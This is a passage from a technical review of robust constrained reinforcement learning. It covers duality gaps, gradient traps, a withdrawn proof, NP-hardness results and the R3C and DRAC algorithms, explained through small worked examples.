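|---|---|---|
| Fast | V = 6, C = 2 | V = 9, C = 5 |
| Slow | V = 2, C = 2 | V = 2, C = 2 |

If the nominal model is the sluggish engine, every policy has a cost of 2, so λ starts at 0.5 and the augmented multiplier at 0. With λ at 0.5, the agent prefers to drive fast. The worn brakes are more damaging only when λ is above 1, so the adversary keeps the sluggish engine. The cost stays at 2, and the update sets λ to 0.5 again. After this, the only change is that the agent drives fast more and more often.

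The run satisfies both averaged bounds. Under the sluggish engine, the fast policy gets more reward than π* and stays within budget. But with worn brakes its cost is 5, twice the budget. With the multiplier capped at 10, its robust score is 9 − 10 × 2.5 = −16. Always driving slowly scores 2, and running longer never closes this gap.

The example appears to meet the main assumptions. The set is convex and rectangular, and the slow policy is safe for every element of it. Giving the other states a small starting probability changes the figures only slightly. The paper states that its rate extends to general rectangular sets with a larger constant. Unless a condition in one of its supporting lemmas rules this example out, the third result cannot hold for all such sets. The example does not affect the first two results.

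A better fixed point exists at λ = 7/3, where the adversary plays the worn brakes and the agent drives fast on one trip in six, which uses the budget exactly. The starting value of λ therefore matters here as well. Solving the adversary's problem nearly exactly in every round does not help, because the fast policy is least rewarding under the sluggish engine when λ = 0.5.

A check after training would catch the failure. Φ is always set by a multiplier of 0 or B, so it can be computed from two ordinary robust evaluations of a saved policy, one at each value. In the example, the evaluations give 6 and −16, so Φ is −16, the lower of the two. The same check could pick the best policy from a run, which would remove the need to deploy an average.

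The 1/ε³ rate does not by itself contradict the 2026 proof that near-optimal policies for RCMDPs can be NP-hard to find, nor does it show that RCMDPs are easy. NP-hardness concerns how computation grows with the size of the problem, while the rate describes growth with accuracy and leaves out the problem-dependent constants. The two results may also concern different objectives. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification*, Kitamura and colleagues define the RCMDP by the strict worst case, as Ganguly and colleagues do, and Φ without a cap is the same problem. If the hardness proof uses that definition, the cap is one difference between the two objectives, though perhaps not an important one if B has to be very large.

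### From the theorem to neural networks

MDPO-Robust-Lagrangian replaces the value tables with neural networks. A critic estimates the reward return and each cost return. Several gradient steps per batch approximate the KL-penalised policy update. The adversary estimates its gradient from sampled trajectories and clips its parameters to the uncertainty set.

The practical algorithm differs from the theory in several ways. Its policy steps average over states that the old policy visited, whereas the theory uses the current policy's states. The main version also clips the multiplier at zero in the usual way. A second version, MDPO-Robust-Augmented-Lagrangian, uses the augmented update, so comparing the two versions is a direct test of that update.

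Bossens and Nitanda compare three families of learning algorithms on three tasks. MDPO is their mirror-descent method with networks, MCPMD is an earlier mirror-descent method that uses complete sampled returns, and PPO is a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They test each family with and without a multiplier and with and without an adversary. According to A*STAR, the Singapore research agency where both researchers work, the tasks cover inventory management and continuous control.

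In the Cartpole task, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The agent earns 1 per step until the cart leaves a 4.8-metre track or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. The constraint cost is the cart's speed minus 0.15, and its discounted sum must not exceed zero. The adversary can scale each of the four state variables up or down, within a range five times as wide as in the earlier work the task comes from. Bossens and Nitanda shortened the episodes to keep the constraint satisfiable.

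The formula for these disturbances has one set of scaling factors for all states. Read literally, the formula makes the uncertainty set non-rectangular, like brake wear that affects every speed. The main theorem would then not cover Cartpole, even with exact calculations.

The tests move the dynamics from the nominal model towards the corners of the uncertainty set. At distortion level x, each parameter moves x² of the way to its upper or lower limit, so a level of 0.5 covers a quarter of the distance. The tests include every combination of directions, or 16 for four parameters. The adversary could find worse dynamics between these directions, and the paper cautions that its minimum scores may miss the true worst case.

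### Cartpole results

After 20,000 training steps, robust MDPO without a constraint had the highest return. Both it and PPO did well on reward but poorly on cost, which neither was trained to limit. The robust version with the augmented multiplier had by far the lowest constraint cost at every distortion level.

MDPO with a multiplier had about the same mean penalised return with the adversary as without it, and both versions scored far higher than the PPO and MCPMD versions with a multiplier. Adding the adversary improved the minimum penalised return. A robust method should produce this pattern, and the comparison isolates the adversary's effect fairly well because the learning algorithm stays the same.

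After 200,000 steps, robust MDPO with a multiplier had the highest mean penalised return, with or without augmentation. However, the MCPMD methods had largely caught up in the test curves, and the paper describes all three families as competitive. Much of MDPO's advantage on this task was therefore faster learning, and the augmented update helped most clearly early in training.

Bossens and Nitanda also report a signed penalised return, which gives credit for unused budget. They argue that a policy that leaves some budget unused is more likely to remain safe under untested dynamics. That is reasonable for robustness, but the score can also reward an agent for being more cautious than the budget requires.

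A separate experiment compared schedules for the KL penalty on the policy. A fixed penalty worked reasonably well across tasks and was used in the main experiments. The augmented version with a linearly changing penalty that restarted periodically gave the best overall results for robust constrained training. A geometric schedule did well for the version with a clipped multiplier.

The adversary has the same target in all the robust versions with a multiplier, so the experiments test the effect of having an adversary but not whether it should attack the Lagrangian, the reward or the cost. They also don't show how much the nested order contributes, because no version updates the same agent and adversary simultaneously.

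## Counterexamples on duality gaps, conflicting gradients and hardness

Most Lagrangian methods for RCMDPs choose λ outside the policy search and rely on strong duality to recover the solution of the original problem. This can fail because the problem's value may depend on whether the policy or λ is chosen first. Even when it doesn't, the agent may never find its best response to λ. In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues proposed a method meant to avoid both problems, but its central proof turned out to be wrong.

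### Why duality holds when the dynamics are fixed

For a single P, one can describe a policy by its occupancy measure ω(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. The Lagrangian is then

L = Σ ω(s, a) · (r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)) + λd

An occupancy measure is possible if its entries are non-negative and the visits to every state s′ add up correctly:

Σ over a of ω(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ · Σ over s, a of P(s′ | s, a) · ω(s, a)

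Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. These equations are linear, so the average of two possible occupancy measures is also possible, and a single policy produces it. That policy takes action a in state s with probability ω(s, a) divided by the sum of ω over all actions in s. L is linear in ω for fixed λ and in λ for fixed ω, so the minimax argument given earlier applies. If some policy is under budget by a margin, the best λ is finite.

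With separate worst cases, each policy has two occupancy measures, one under each P. A policy that matches the average of two other policies' occupancy measures under one P may not match it under the other. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) constructed a robust problem in which the worst-case occupancy measures do not form a convex set. The usual proof of a zero duality gap needs convexity, so it fails here, but the example doesn't show that the two orders of play ever have different values.

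### A two-state problem with a gap

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues give what they describe as the first explicit example of a duality gap. Their example has two states, which we can think of as a car driving or resting. Each step of driving earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, say in engine heat. While driving, the agent can carry on or try to stop. The adversary chooses the probability that an attempt to stop succeeds, between 25% and 75%. After one step of rest, the car always drives again.

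Under any one set of dynamics, the reward return and the cost return are the same number. Their worst cases still differ, because the car drives least when stopping usually works and most when it rarely works. With γ = 0.5, an agent that tries to stop with probability x gets

worst V = 16 / (8 + 3x)  and  worst C = 16 / (8 + x)

Take a budget of 1.9. The agent stays within it by trying to stop at least 42% of the time, and its best worst-case reward is then 1.727. If λ moves first, its best value is 27/11, or about 2.45, which gives these scores:

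| Chance of trying to stop | Worst reward | Worst cost | Score at λ = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.755 |
| 42% | 1.727 | 1.900 | 1.727 |
| 100% | 1.455 | 1.778 | 1.755 |

The gap is 1.755 − 1.727, or about 0.027. In the earlier CMDP with a fast and a slow policy, the correct mixture tied with the two extremes at the best λ. Here the correct policy scores less than both extremes, and no other λ makes it a best response. An agent that responds fully to λ will therefore jump between never stopping and always trying to stop.

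The numbers in the paper need correcting. Ma and colleagues use a threshold that corresponds to a budget of 1, but the lowest worst-case cost any policy can reach is 1.778, so no policy can meet it. Their formula for the best safe policy would require a stopping probability of 8. They also report a gap of 21/22, with the original problem's value above the dual's. This is impossible because choosing after λ cannot leave the agent worse off. Their general formulas give the gap of 0.027 at a budget of 1.9, so their conclusion still holds.

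The gap also depends on what counts as a policy. Suppose that before the trip the agent tosses a weighted coin, whose result the adversary can't see, to choose between never stopping (55% probability) and always trying to stop (45%). The worst-case reward is then 1.755 and the worst-case cost is exactly 1.9, so the gap closes. To match this mixture, an ordinary policy would have to try to stop 37% of the time if stopping usually works and 42% of the time if it rarely works, and it can't do both. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong duality holds over a different space of policies. Drawing a whole policy at random has the drawback described earlier, since in 55% of draws the car incurs a cost of 2 on every trip.

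The duality gap grows from 0.027 to 0.173 when reward and cost share a worst case. Both equal V under any one set of dynamics, so the score is V − λ(V − 1.9). At λ = 1 the score is 1.9 for every policy and every choice by the adversary, and this is the lowest value achievable when λ is chosen first.

### When the reward and cost gradients cancel

Even with no duality gap, the agent must maximise the Lagrangian at the chosen λ. Kitamura and colleagues show that policy gradient can get stuck doing this when reward and cost have different worst-case dynamics.

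Their example has two possible dynamics, P₁ and P₂, and two actions, and every state is a possible start. For the two policies that matter, P₁ is worst for reward and P₂ is worst for cost. The agent's initial policy always takes the second action. Switching to the first action raises the reward under P₁ but also raises the cost under P₂. At λ = 1 the two effects cancel in every state, so the gradient favours neither action, although always taking the first action would score higher. A small adjustment in favour of the second action makes the initial policy a strict local solution, meaning that every small change of policy lowers the score.

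By the theorem, for any discount factor γ there is an RCMDP whose local solution falls short of the best score by at least 3γH/16, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return. At γ = 0.4 that is 0.125 out of a maximum of 1.67, and at γ = 0.99 it is 18.6 out of 100. This shortfall can occur even when the multiplier λ is optimal, because the budget only adds a constant to the agent's score at fixed λ, and Kitamura and colleagues prove that some budget makes the λ in their example optimal.

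An invented example makes the mechanism easier to follow. Half of all trips start at junction A and half at junction B.

- From A, the car can go straight along a back lane and cover a distance of 5, or turn onto a side road and cover 5.9.
- From B, it can go straight onto the motorway and cover 7 with one unit of tailgating, or turn onto the side road and cover 5.9 with none.

The only uncertainty is whether the turn at A is open. If it is closed, a diversion takes the car to B. The worst case for reward leaves the turn open, because the diversion would give the car a chance to use the faster motorway. The worst case for cost closes it. If the agent turns with probability x at A and y at B, then

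V = 6 + 0.45x − 0.55y  and  C = ½(1 + x)(1 − y)

Suppose the agent starts by going straight at both junctions, with λ = 1. Raising the probability of turning at A increases reward at a rate of 0.45 and cost at a rate of 0.5. Raising the probability of turning at B reduces reward at a rate of 0.55 and cost at a rate of 0.5. Either change lowers the score slightly, and so does any small combination of the two. Yet always turning at both junctions scores 0.4 more than never turning. If the agent raised both probabilities equally, the score would not exceed its starting level until each probability passed 20%.

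If the budget is zero, λ = 1 is an optimal multiplier, because always turning is both the best response and the best policy that never tailgates. A multiplier that keeps learning would get the agent unstuck in this case. The stuck policy exceeds the budget, so λ rises, and above 1.1 turning at B becomes worthwhile. Once the agent always turns at B, turning at A becomes worthwhile too.

### What a stationary point guarantees

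Wang and colleagues prove convergence for a robust primal-dual algorithm that uses separate worst cases for reward and cost. Each iteration updates λ from the worst-case cost, then moves the policy along the gradient of the worst-case reward minus λ times the gradient of the worst-case cost. The algorithm also pulls λ weakly towards zero, with a strength that fades during training, which adds some of the curvature described earlier.

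The algorithm also caps λ. If some policy is under budget by a margin ζ in the worst case, the best λ is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)). With ζ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2,000.

After on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations, at least one iterate is nearly stationary, so a further gradient step would hardly move either the policy or λ. If λ is below its cap at that point, the policy exceeds the budget by at most 2ε under every member of the uncertainty set. Convergence to a stationary point does not usually provide such a safety guarantee. The guarantee does not hold if λ has reached the cap, and a higher cap requires more iterations.

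The theorem gives no guarantee about reward. If the budget in the junction example is 0.5, going straight at both junctions uses it exactly, so λ does not change, and at any λ between 0.9 and 1.1 the agent does not change either. The pair is a stationary point within budget, with a worst-case reward of 6. Always turning at A and turning half the time at B has the same worst-case cost but a reward of 6.175. There is no duality gap here, since both orders of play have a value of 6.175.

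The proof also assumes that the Lagrangian's gradients change smoothly, but they do not when the worst case switches abruptly. Wang and colleagues address this for uncertainty sets in which the adversary can send the agent to any state with a fixed small probability. They replace the worst state's value with a smooth approximation and show that the assumption then holds.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated MDPs and two grid tasks, comparing it with a non-robust method and a heuristic based on the work of Russel, Mankowitz and their co-authors. The heuristic puts worst-case values into the ordinary policy-gradient formula. Both robust methods stayed within the worst-case limit, and Wang and colleagues' method earned more reward than the heuristic. The non-robust method earned the most reward but broke the constraint.

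Wang and colleagues object that the heuristic's update is not a true gradient, because the worst dynamics change with the policy. But as explained earlier, that dependence does not affect the gradient when the worst case is unique. The objection is therefore weaker for RCPG, which trains on trajectories from the worst case for whichever return its adversary attacks.

### One gradient at a time

The epigraph form is a standard way to rewrite a constrained problem without a multiplier. It introduces a reward target z and looks for the highest z that some policy can reach within budget. For a given target, the agent minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

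Δ(π, z) = max( z − V(π), C(π) − d )

As in the strict RCMDP, V is the lowest reward over the uncertainty set and C is the highest cost. The target is reachable if the agent can bring Δ to zero or below, and too high otherwise.

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this form to train controllers for simulated systems with known dynamics, including an F16 fighter jet. They point out that a large λ scales up the constraint's gradient and can make training unstable, whereas z only shifts one of the two terms. A target is also easier to interpret than a multiplier because it has the same units as the objective.

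Kitamura and colleagues brought the method to RCMDPs with EpiRC-PGS, which has two loops. The inner loop holds z fixed and follows the gradient of whichever shortfall is larger, under that shortfall's worst dynamics. The outer loop is a bisection search over the range from 0 to H. At each step it tries the midpoint and keeps the upper half if the agent reached the target, or the lower half if it did not. At γ = 0.99, seven halvings reduce the range from 100 to about 0.8.

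They expected the inner loop to avoid the cancellation because it never adds the reward and cost gradients. They claimed to prove that Δ has no bad local solutions when every state is a possible start, and that the algorithm therefore finds an ε-optimal policy in O(1/ε⁴) evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

### The erratum

The paper now opens with an erratum that withdraws both claims. The error concerns policies at which several worst cases tie. At these policies the gradient of the maximum is not unique, and any weighted average of the tied gradients also counts as a gradient. The proof showed that no individual tied gradient could be zero at a bad policy, then assumed that no average could be zero either. But nonzero gradients can average to zero, as the erratum illustrates with the numbers −1 and 1.

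The epigraph form was supposed to avoid this same cancellation. When the two shortfalls are nearly equal, the inner loop steps along one gradient, which increases the other shortfall, and then steps along the other gradient. Over many steps, this is close to following a weighted sum of the two gradients.

The junction example shows this with a single budget and a rectangular set. With the budget still at 0.5, a target of 6.1 is reachable because the best safe policy earns 6.175. An agent that starts by going straight falls short on reward, so it begins to turn at A. That raises its cost, and at x = 0.105 both shortfalls are 0.053. Raising x further makes the cost shortfall worse, lowering it makes the reward shortfall worse, and a small increase in y does not help. The inner loop stays near this point, so the bisection search wrongly classifies 6.1 as unreachable.

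In the 2026 paper that the erratum cites, Kitamura and colleagues show that even a robust problem with no constraint can have a bad local solution. The example has two ordinary states, a costly state and two possible dynamics, with γ = 0.9. Under the first dynamics:

- In state 1, the first action stays put and the second leads to the costly state.
- In state 2, the first action leads to state 1 and the second stays put.
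- The costly state charges 1 and leads to state 2.

The second dynamics swap the roles of states 1 and 2. The agent starts in each of the two ordinary states 45% of the time and in the costly state 10% of the time. If it always takes the first action, it never enters the costly state after the start, and its worst-case cost is 0.1. If it always takes the second action, it may pass through the costly state once before settling, and its worst-case cost is 0.505.

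The policies in between are much worse, because the agent can go round a loop and incur the cost each time. Taking each action half the time has a cost of about 1.94. Any small change to the policy that always takes the second action raises the worst-case cost. If the agent changes its behaviour in only one state, the increase is about 7.3 per unit of probability. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if gradient steps of small size η start from this policy, no action's probability ever changes by more than 3η.

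*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) establishes that robust MDPs can have suboptimal strict local solutions, and proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the agent is not allowed to randomise.

### Which problem is hard

A bad local solution makes gradient steps fail from certain starting points, but another algorithm might still succeed. The 2026 paper shows that no efficient algorithm exists for two kinds of problem unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

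The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It asks whether one can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is true", and holds if at least one of them does. Kitamura and colleagues turn a formula into a robust MDP as follows:

1. There is one possible set of dynamics for every clause, and the adversary's choice sends the agent to that clause.
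2. The agent picks one of the three variables in the clause and moves to that variable's state.
3. There it chooses true or false. If its choice satisfies the clause, it pays nothing. If not, it pays 1 at every later step.

The agent's policy at a variable's state cannot depend on which clause led there, so the policy amounts to one assignment of true and false to all the variables. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy has a worst-case cost of zero. If it isn't, every policy, even a randomised one, costs at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ) under some clause. At γ = 0.9 this is about 3.6, half the largest possible cost. An algorithm that always found a policy with a worst-case cost less than 0.5γ³/(1 − γ) above the minimum would solve 3-SAT.

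This set of dynamics is finite but not rectangular. The proof for the rectangular case gives each clause its own cost function and constraint, and lets the adversary choose only which clause the agent visits first. Cost function m includes a cost for visiting clause m, so the worst-case dynamics for that function send the agent there. Some policy satisfies every constraint exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every policy exceeds some budget by at least γ²/(2(2 − γ)), or 0.37 at γ = 0.9. Even deciding whether a safe policy exists is therefore NP-hard.

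The rectangular result needs one constraint per clause, so it does not cover the single budget used in most of the experiments described so far. With one budget and an sa-rectangular set, finding the lowest worst-case cost is an ordinary robust MDP, so checking whether a safe policy exists is easy. The hardness proofs leave open how hard it is to find the best safe policy. Without rectangularity, a single budget is enough to make the problem hard, because the first reduction has only one cost function.

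### What survives the correction

The erratum does not withdraw the theorem on conflicting gradients, which comes from an explicit example and not from the mistaken argument about averages. The junction example shows the same effect in a case one can check by hand. The epigraph form is still an exact restatement of the RCMDP, and the bisection search still works if another method solves the inner problem, but policy gradient is no longer guaranteed to solve it.

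The experimental results also remain valid as observations. Kitamura et al. (2024) tested EpiRC-PGS on random problems with five constraints, using five random sets of dynamics, a rectangular set and a CMDP. It found feasible policies with good returns in all three settings, while the Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in the rectangular one. Averaging the Lagrangian method's policies did not reliably fix this. Random problems may rarely contain the kind of trap built into a counterexample.

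The 2026 paper lists three other papers, from 2023 and 2024, that also treated robust MDPs as free of bad local solutions in settings where this is false or unproven. One of them, by Qiuhao Wang, Ho and Petrik, contained a proof that bounded a non-negative quantity by a non-positive one. Kitamura and his 2024 co-authors had spotted that error and believed their own proof repaired it.

Ma and colleagues compare their method, which takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, with the withdrawn 1/ε⁴ rate. That comparison is no longer meaningful, but their theorem does not depend on the withdrawn result. The theorem allows an error that grows with the width of the uncertainty set, so it does not contradict the hardness proof, which uses the widest possible uncertainty sets.

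### Traps with separate worst cases, a gap with a shared one

Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions under which gradient steps do find a near-optimal policy for a robust MDP, provided every state is a possible starting state. The first is that every policy has unique worst-case dynamics, which a strong enough penalty on the adversary's distance from the nominal model can ensure. The second is that, whenever several worst cases tie, one of them is at least as bad as the rest for every state and action. Unconstrained problems with sa-rectangular sets satisfy the second condition. For s-rectangular sets, the question is open.

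These conditions affect what the adversary should attack. If the objective and constraint share a worst case, fixing λ gives an unconstrained robust MDP, which has no bad local solutions when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. Their gradients can cancel if each has its own worst case.

At λ = 1 in the junction example, the side road has a combined score of 5.9 and the motorway has 7 − 1 = 6. An adversary that attacks the Lagrangian therefore leaves the turn at A open. Turning there raises the agent's score by 0.45 and adds no cost, so the agent is no longer stuck.

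But now there is a duality gap. With a budget of 0.5, the agent learns to turn at A and go straight at B. While the turn is open, only the trips from B involve tailgating, so the measured cost is exactly 0.5 and λ stops changing. The reward is 6.45, which is more than any policy can guarantee within budget (6.175). If the turn closes, every trip ends up on the motorway and the cost is 1, twice the budget.

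## Separate adversaries for reward and cost in R3C and DRAC

In the junction example, an adversary that attacked only cost would have closed the turn at every value of λ, and the multiplier's update would have used the higher cost. Two methods handle cost separately from reward in this way. R3C ("robust return, robust constraint") compares a few simulators and takes the worst reward and the worst cost separately. Dually robust actor-critic (DRAC, 2023) trains one adversary against reward and another against safety, and gives each state its own multiplier.

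### One step in three simulators

Mankowitz and colleagues released R3C in October 2020 and revised the paper in March 2021. They added it to two existing algorithms for continuous control, D4PG and DMPO, which both train a critic alongside the policy. The uncertainty set consists of three copies of a physics simulator that differ in one setting, such as a pole with a mass of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. One of the copies is the nominal model. Training goes as follows:

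1. The agent takes an action in the nominal simulator and receives a reward and a cost.
2. The other simulators take the same action from the same state for one step. The algorithm stores all the resulting next states together.
3. For a batch of stored steps, one critic estimates the reward return from each next state and another estimates the cost return. The reward critic's training target uses the lowest reward estimate, and the cost critic's uses the highest cost estimate.
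4. The policy moves towards actions with a higher V − λC.
5. λ rises if the worst-case cost estimate is above the budget and falls if it is below.

The adversary therefore needs no separate training. Rectangularity also allows it to choose a different simulator at every step, so the pole can be light at one step and heavy at the next.

The agent acts only in the nominal simulator, so a wrong worst-case estimate can't fill the training data with one state, a problem Bossens found in RCPG. But the critics learn little about situations that arise only after several steps with a heavy pole, because every simulated step with that pole starts from a state the agent reached with the light one.

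### What the convergence proof covers

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates of the worst-case cost estimates converge. Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 the error halves within about 69 rounds. The same result was already known for worst-case reward.

They also state that the combined value V − λC has this property, but the appendix stops where the proof should begin. The claim can't be right as stated, because the combined value doesn't contain enough information to compute the next one. Suppose λ = 1 and the adversary can choose between two next states. If both states have a reward return of 5 and no cost, both combined values are 5, and taking the worst reward and the worst cost separately also gives 5. If one state has a reward return of 6 and a cost of 1 and the other has 9 and 4, the combined values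 are both still 5, but the separate worst cases give 6 − 4 = 2.

This doesn't affect the algorithm, which keeps separate estimates of reward and cost. Each estimate converges, so their combination does too, but the result holds only for a fixed policy and, for the combination, a fixed λ. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) object in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that R3C uses its worst-case values in an ordinary policy-improvement step, which does not guarantee that training as a whole converges.

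### Six tasks and five versions

Mankowitz and colleagues first trained non-robust constrained agents on ten tasks. Each agent learned to satisfy its constraint on average, but as the simulator moved away from the training conditions, returns fell and constraint violations rose.

The main comparison has six tasks:

| Task | Constraint | Budget | What changes | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
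| Cartpole swing-up | Balance velocity | 0.115 | Slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Cartpole swing-up | Balance velocity | 0.115 | Joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 |
| Cartpole swing-up | Balance velocity | 0.115 | Pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Quadruped walk | Joint angle | 0.7 | Shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Walker walk | Joint velocity | 0.1 | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
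| Walker walk | Joint velocity | 0.1 | Torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

Of the 55 test settings, 39 are outside the range of the training values, so the tests mostly measure how well robustness carries over to dynamics that the adversary could not choose.

The five versions of the algorithm differ in which estimates they use. Suppose the next states in the nominal, sluggish-engine and worn-brakes simulators have reward returns of 8, 6 and 9, and cost returns of 3, 2 and 5. The second column below gives the reward and cost estimates each version would use. The other columns give the published results, averaged over all tasks and test settings.

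| Worst case applied to | Reward and cost used | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | D4PG penalised return | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot | DMPO penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 and 3 | 673 | 0.18 | 491 | 599 | 0.19 | 411 |
| Reward only | 6 and 3 | 708 | 0.17 | 542 | 686 | 0.19 | 500 |
| Cost only | 8 and 5 | 684 | 0.11 | 579 | 674 | 0.12 | 556 |
| Both (R3C) | 6 and 5 | 734 | 0.10 | 635 | 752 | 0.10 | 653 |
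| Cost, with average reward | 7.67 and 5 | 723 | 0.12 | 601 | – | – | – |

Making only the reward robust barely changes the overshoot, while making only the cost robust cuts it by more than a third. The gains in penalised return are nearly additive. With DMPO, the reward worst case adds 88 points and the cost worst case adds 144, a sum of 233 before rounding, and using both adds 242. With D4PG, the corresponding gains are 51, 87 and 144. The returns have margins of ±57 to ±93, so the sums may be this close partly by chance, but using both worst cases gives the highest return with either algorithm.

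R3C still breaks the constraint in many of the tests. Its average overshoot of 0.10 equals the whole budget on the walker tasks. The version that averages reward over the simulators does nearly as well overall, but performs worse when the dynamics change a lot.

The results for these versions suggest that reward and cost each need a worst case. They don't show whether the worst cases should be separate, because the comparison doesn't include a version in which reward and cost share one. That version would need only a small change to the code, to use the simulator with the lowest V − λC for both estimates.

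### A noisy multiplier and unused budget

Mankowitz and colleagues examined training on the walker with varying thigh length. In the two versions without a worst case for cost, the agent met the constraint in the nominal simulator and λ quickly fell to zero. Both versions then did badly on the constraint in the test simulator, the same failure as with the car that violates its constraint only when its brakes are worn.

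R3C and the cost-only version satisfied the constraint in both simulators. Their multipliers were noisier and stayed above zero, even though the agent was within budget in the nominal simulator. According to the paper, this is because the multiplier also responds to the other simulators, where the agent may still be over budget, and because the agent receives only single steps from those simulators instead of full runs.

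Costs in both simulators were well below the budget, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that the robust versions can be too conservative. Estimation error may contribute to this. If three simulators have the same true cost and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 0.85 too high on average. Each target builds on earlier estimates, so at γ = 0.99 a steady bias in every target can grow to nearly 100 times its size. That would keep λ above zero after the agent is safe. They do not measure this bias, but an engineer could measure it by running the saved policy in each simulator and comparing its actual cost with the critic's estimate.

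### A limit at every step

R3C limits the expected cost of a whole run, so a car can tailgate briefly and still meet the constraint. DRAC instead requires a safety margin h(s) to be zero or more at every step. For the car, h(s) could be the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the minimum allowed distance.

The adversary here does not choose transition probabilities. It pushes on the machine with a limited force w, and the next state follows exactly from the current state s, the agent's action u and the push w. DRAC judges safety by the smallest margin that will occur from now on:

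Q_h(s, u, w) = lowest value of h over the present and all future steps

After the first step, a safety policy chooses the actions and a safety adversary chooses the pushes. If Q_h is zero or more under the worst push, the action is safe, because the safety policy can protect the machine from then on. The policy's robust invariant set is the set of states from which it can keep h at or above zero forever, whatever the pushes. A fast car close behind a lorry may have a positive margin but be outside every such set, because braking cannot keep the margin from falling below zero.

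Inside the largest robust invariant set, the agent maximises worst-case reward using only actions that keep it in the set. Outside the set, it ignores reward and maximises the lowest future margin.

The definition of Q_h has no discount factor, so repeated updates need not converge. DRAC therefore trains its critic towards a discounted version:

(1 − γ_h) · h(s) + γ_h · min( h(s), Q_h at the next step )

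Updates towards this target converge, and the result approaches the true lowest margin as γ_h approaches 1. For any γ_h below 1, though, a dangerous state can get a positive value and so count as safe. Suppose the car has a margin of 1 metre for ten steps and then goes 10 centimetres over the limit. At γ_h = 0.99, the value at the start is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 1.1, or about +0.005, so the state counts as safe. The value turns negative one step later, at about −0.005, which may be too late. DRAC's theory avoids this problem by assuming that γ_h is close enough to 1.

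### Four players, three critics and a multiplier network

DRAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. It trains a task policy π, which is the one that gets deployed, and the safety policy π_h. Below, u is the task policy's action and u_h the safety policy's. The performance adversary's push is w_r and the safety adversary's is w_c. Each network minimises its loss over a batch of stored steps:

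| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Two reward critics | ( Q(s, u, w) − [ r + γ(Q_next − τ log π(u_next)) ] )² |
| Safety critic | ( Q_h(s, u, w) − [ (1 − γ_h)h(s) + γ_h min(h(s), Q_h,next) ] )² |
| Task policy | τ log π(u) − Q(s, u, w_r) − λ(s) · Q_h(s, u, w_c) |
| Safety policy | −Q_h(s, u_h, w_c) |
| Performance adversary | Q(s, u, w_r) |
| Safety adversary | Q_h(s, u_h, w_c) |
| Multiplier, inside the current safe set | λ(s) · Q_h(s, u, w_c) |
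| Multiplier, outside it | (λ(s) − λ_max)² |

In the critics' losses, u and w are the stored action and push, and "next" marks values at the following state. The entropy bonus has weight τ.

While collecting data, the algorithm picks one of the two adversaries at random to supply each push. It then updates the networks in this order: safety critic, reward critics, task policy, safety policy, performance adversary, safety adversary, multiplier. Finally, it updates τ and the slow-moving copies of the critics, which supply the "next" values. The pseudo-code uses a single learning rate for all the networks, with no time-scale separation.

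DRAC also has a sign error in its multiplier update, which performs gradient ascent on the loss. As written, the update would lower λ at unsafe states inside the current set and push λ away from λ_max outside it. Implementations should use gradient descent here, as for the other losses.

DRAC's safety adversary trains against the safety policy's action, but the task policy's loss uses the same push for a different action. Suppose the safety policy would brake and the task policy would steer left. The most dangerous push for a braking car may come from behind, while for a car steering left it may come from the right. DRAC tests the left turn against the push from behind, so it can rate the turn as safer than it is. In the theory, the adversary finds the worst push for every action. An adversary network could learn to do this if it took the agent's action as an input.

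### Why the multipliers grow outside the safe set

A cumulative budget is a single constraint, so one multiplier is enough. DRAC has a constraint at every state, which means infinitely many when states are continuous, so its multiplier is a network that takes the state as input and returns λ(s). This value can be near zero on an empty road and high behind a lorry. In the state augmentation of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, by contrast, the multiplier is an input to the policy and depends on past violations.

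Ignoring the network, gradient descent on the inside loss changes the multiplier at a state by

λ(s) ← λ(s) − η · Q_h(s, u, w_c)

If the action is safe by a margin, λ(s) falls towards zero. If it is unsafe, λ(s) rises until the agent picks a safer one. But outside the largest invariant set no safe action exists, so λ(s) would rise without limit. For example, if the best achievable safety value at some state is −0.2 and η = 0.1, then under the worst disturbance λ(s) rises by at least 0.02 at every update, whatever the agent learns.

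Letting λ(s) grow towards infinity at these states is right for the agent, since a very large λ(s) makes the reward term negligible and leaves only safety. A network can't output infinity, so DRAC sets an upper limit λ_max and trains the multiplier directly towards it.

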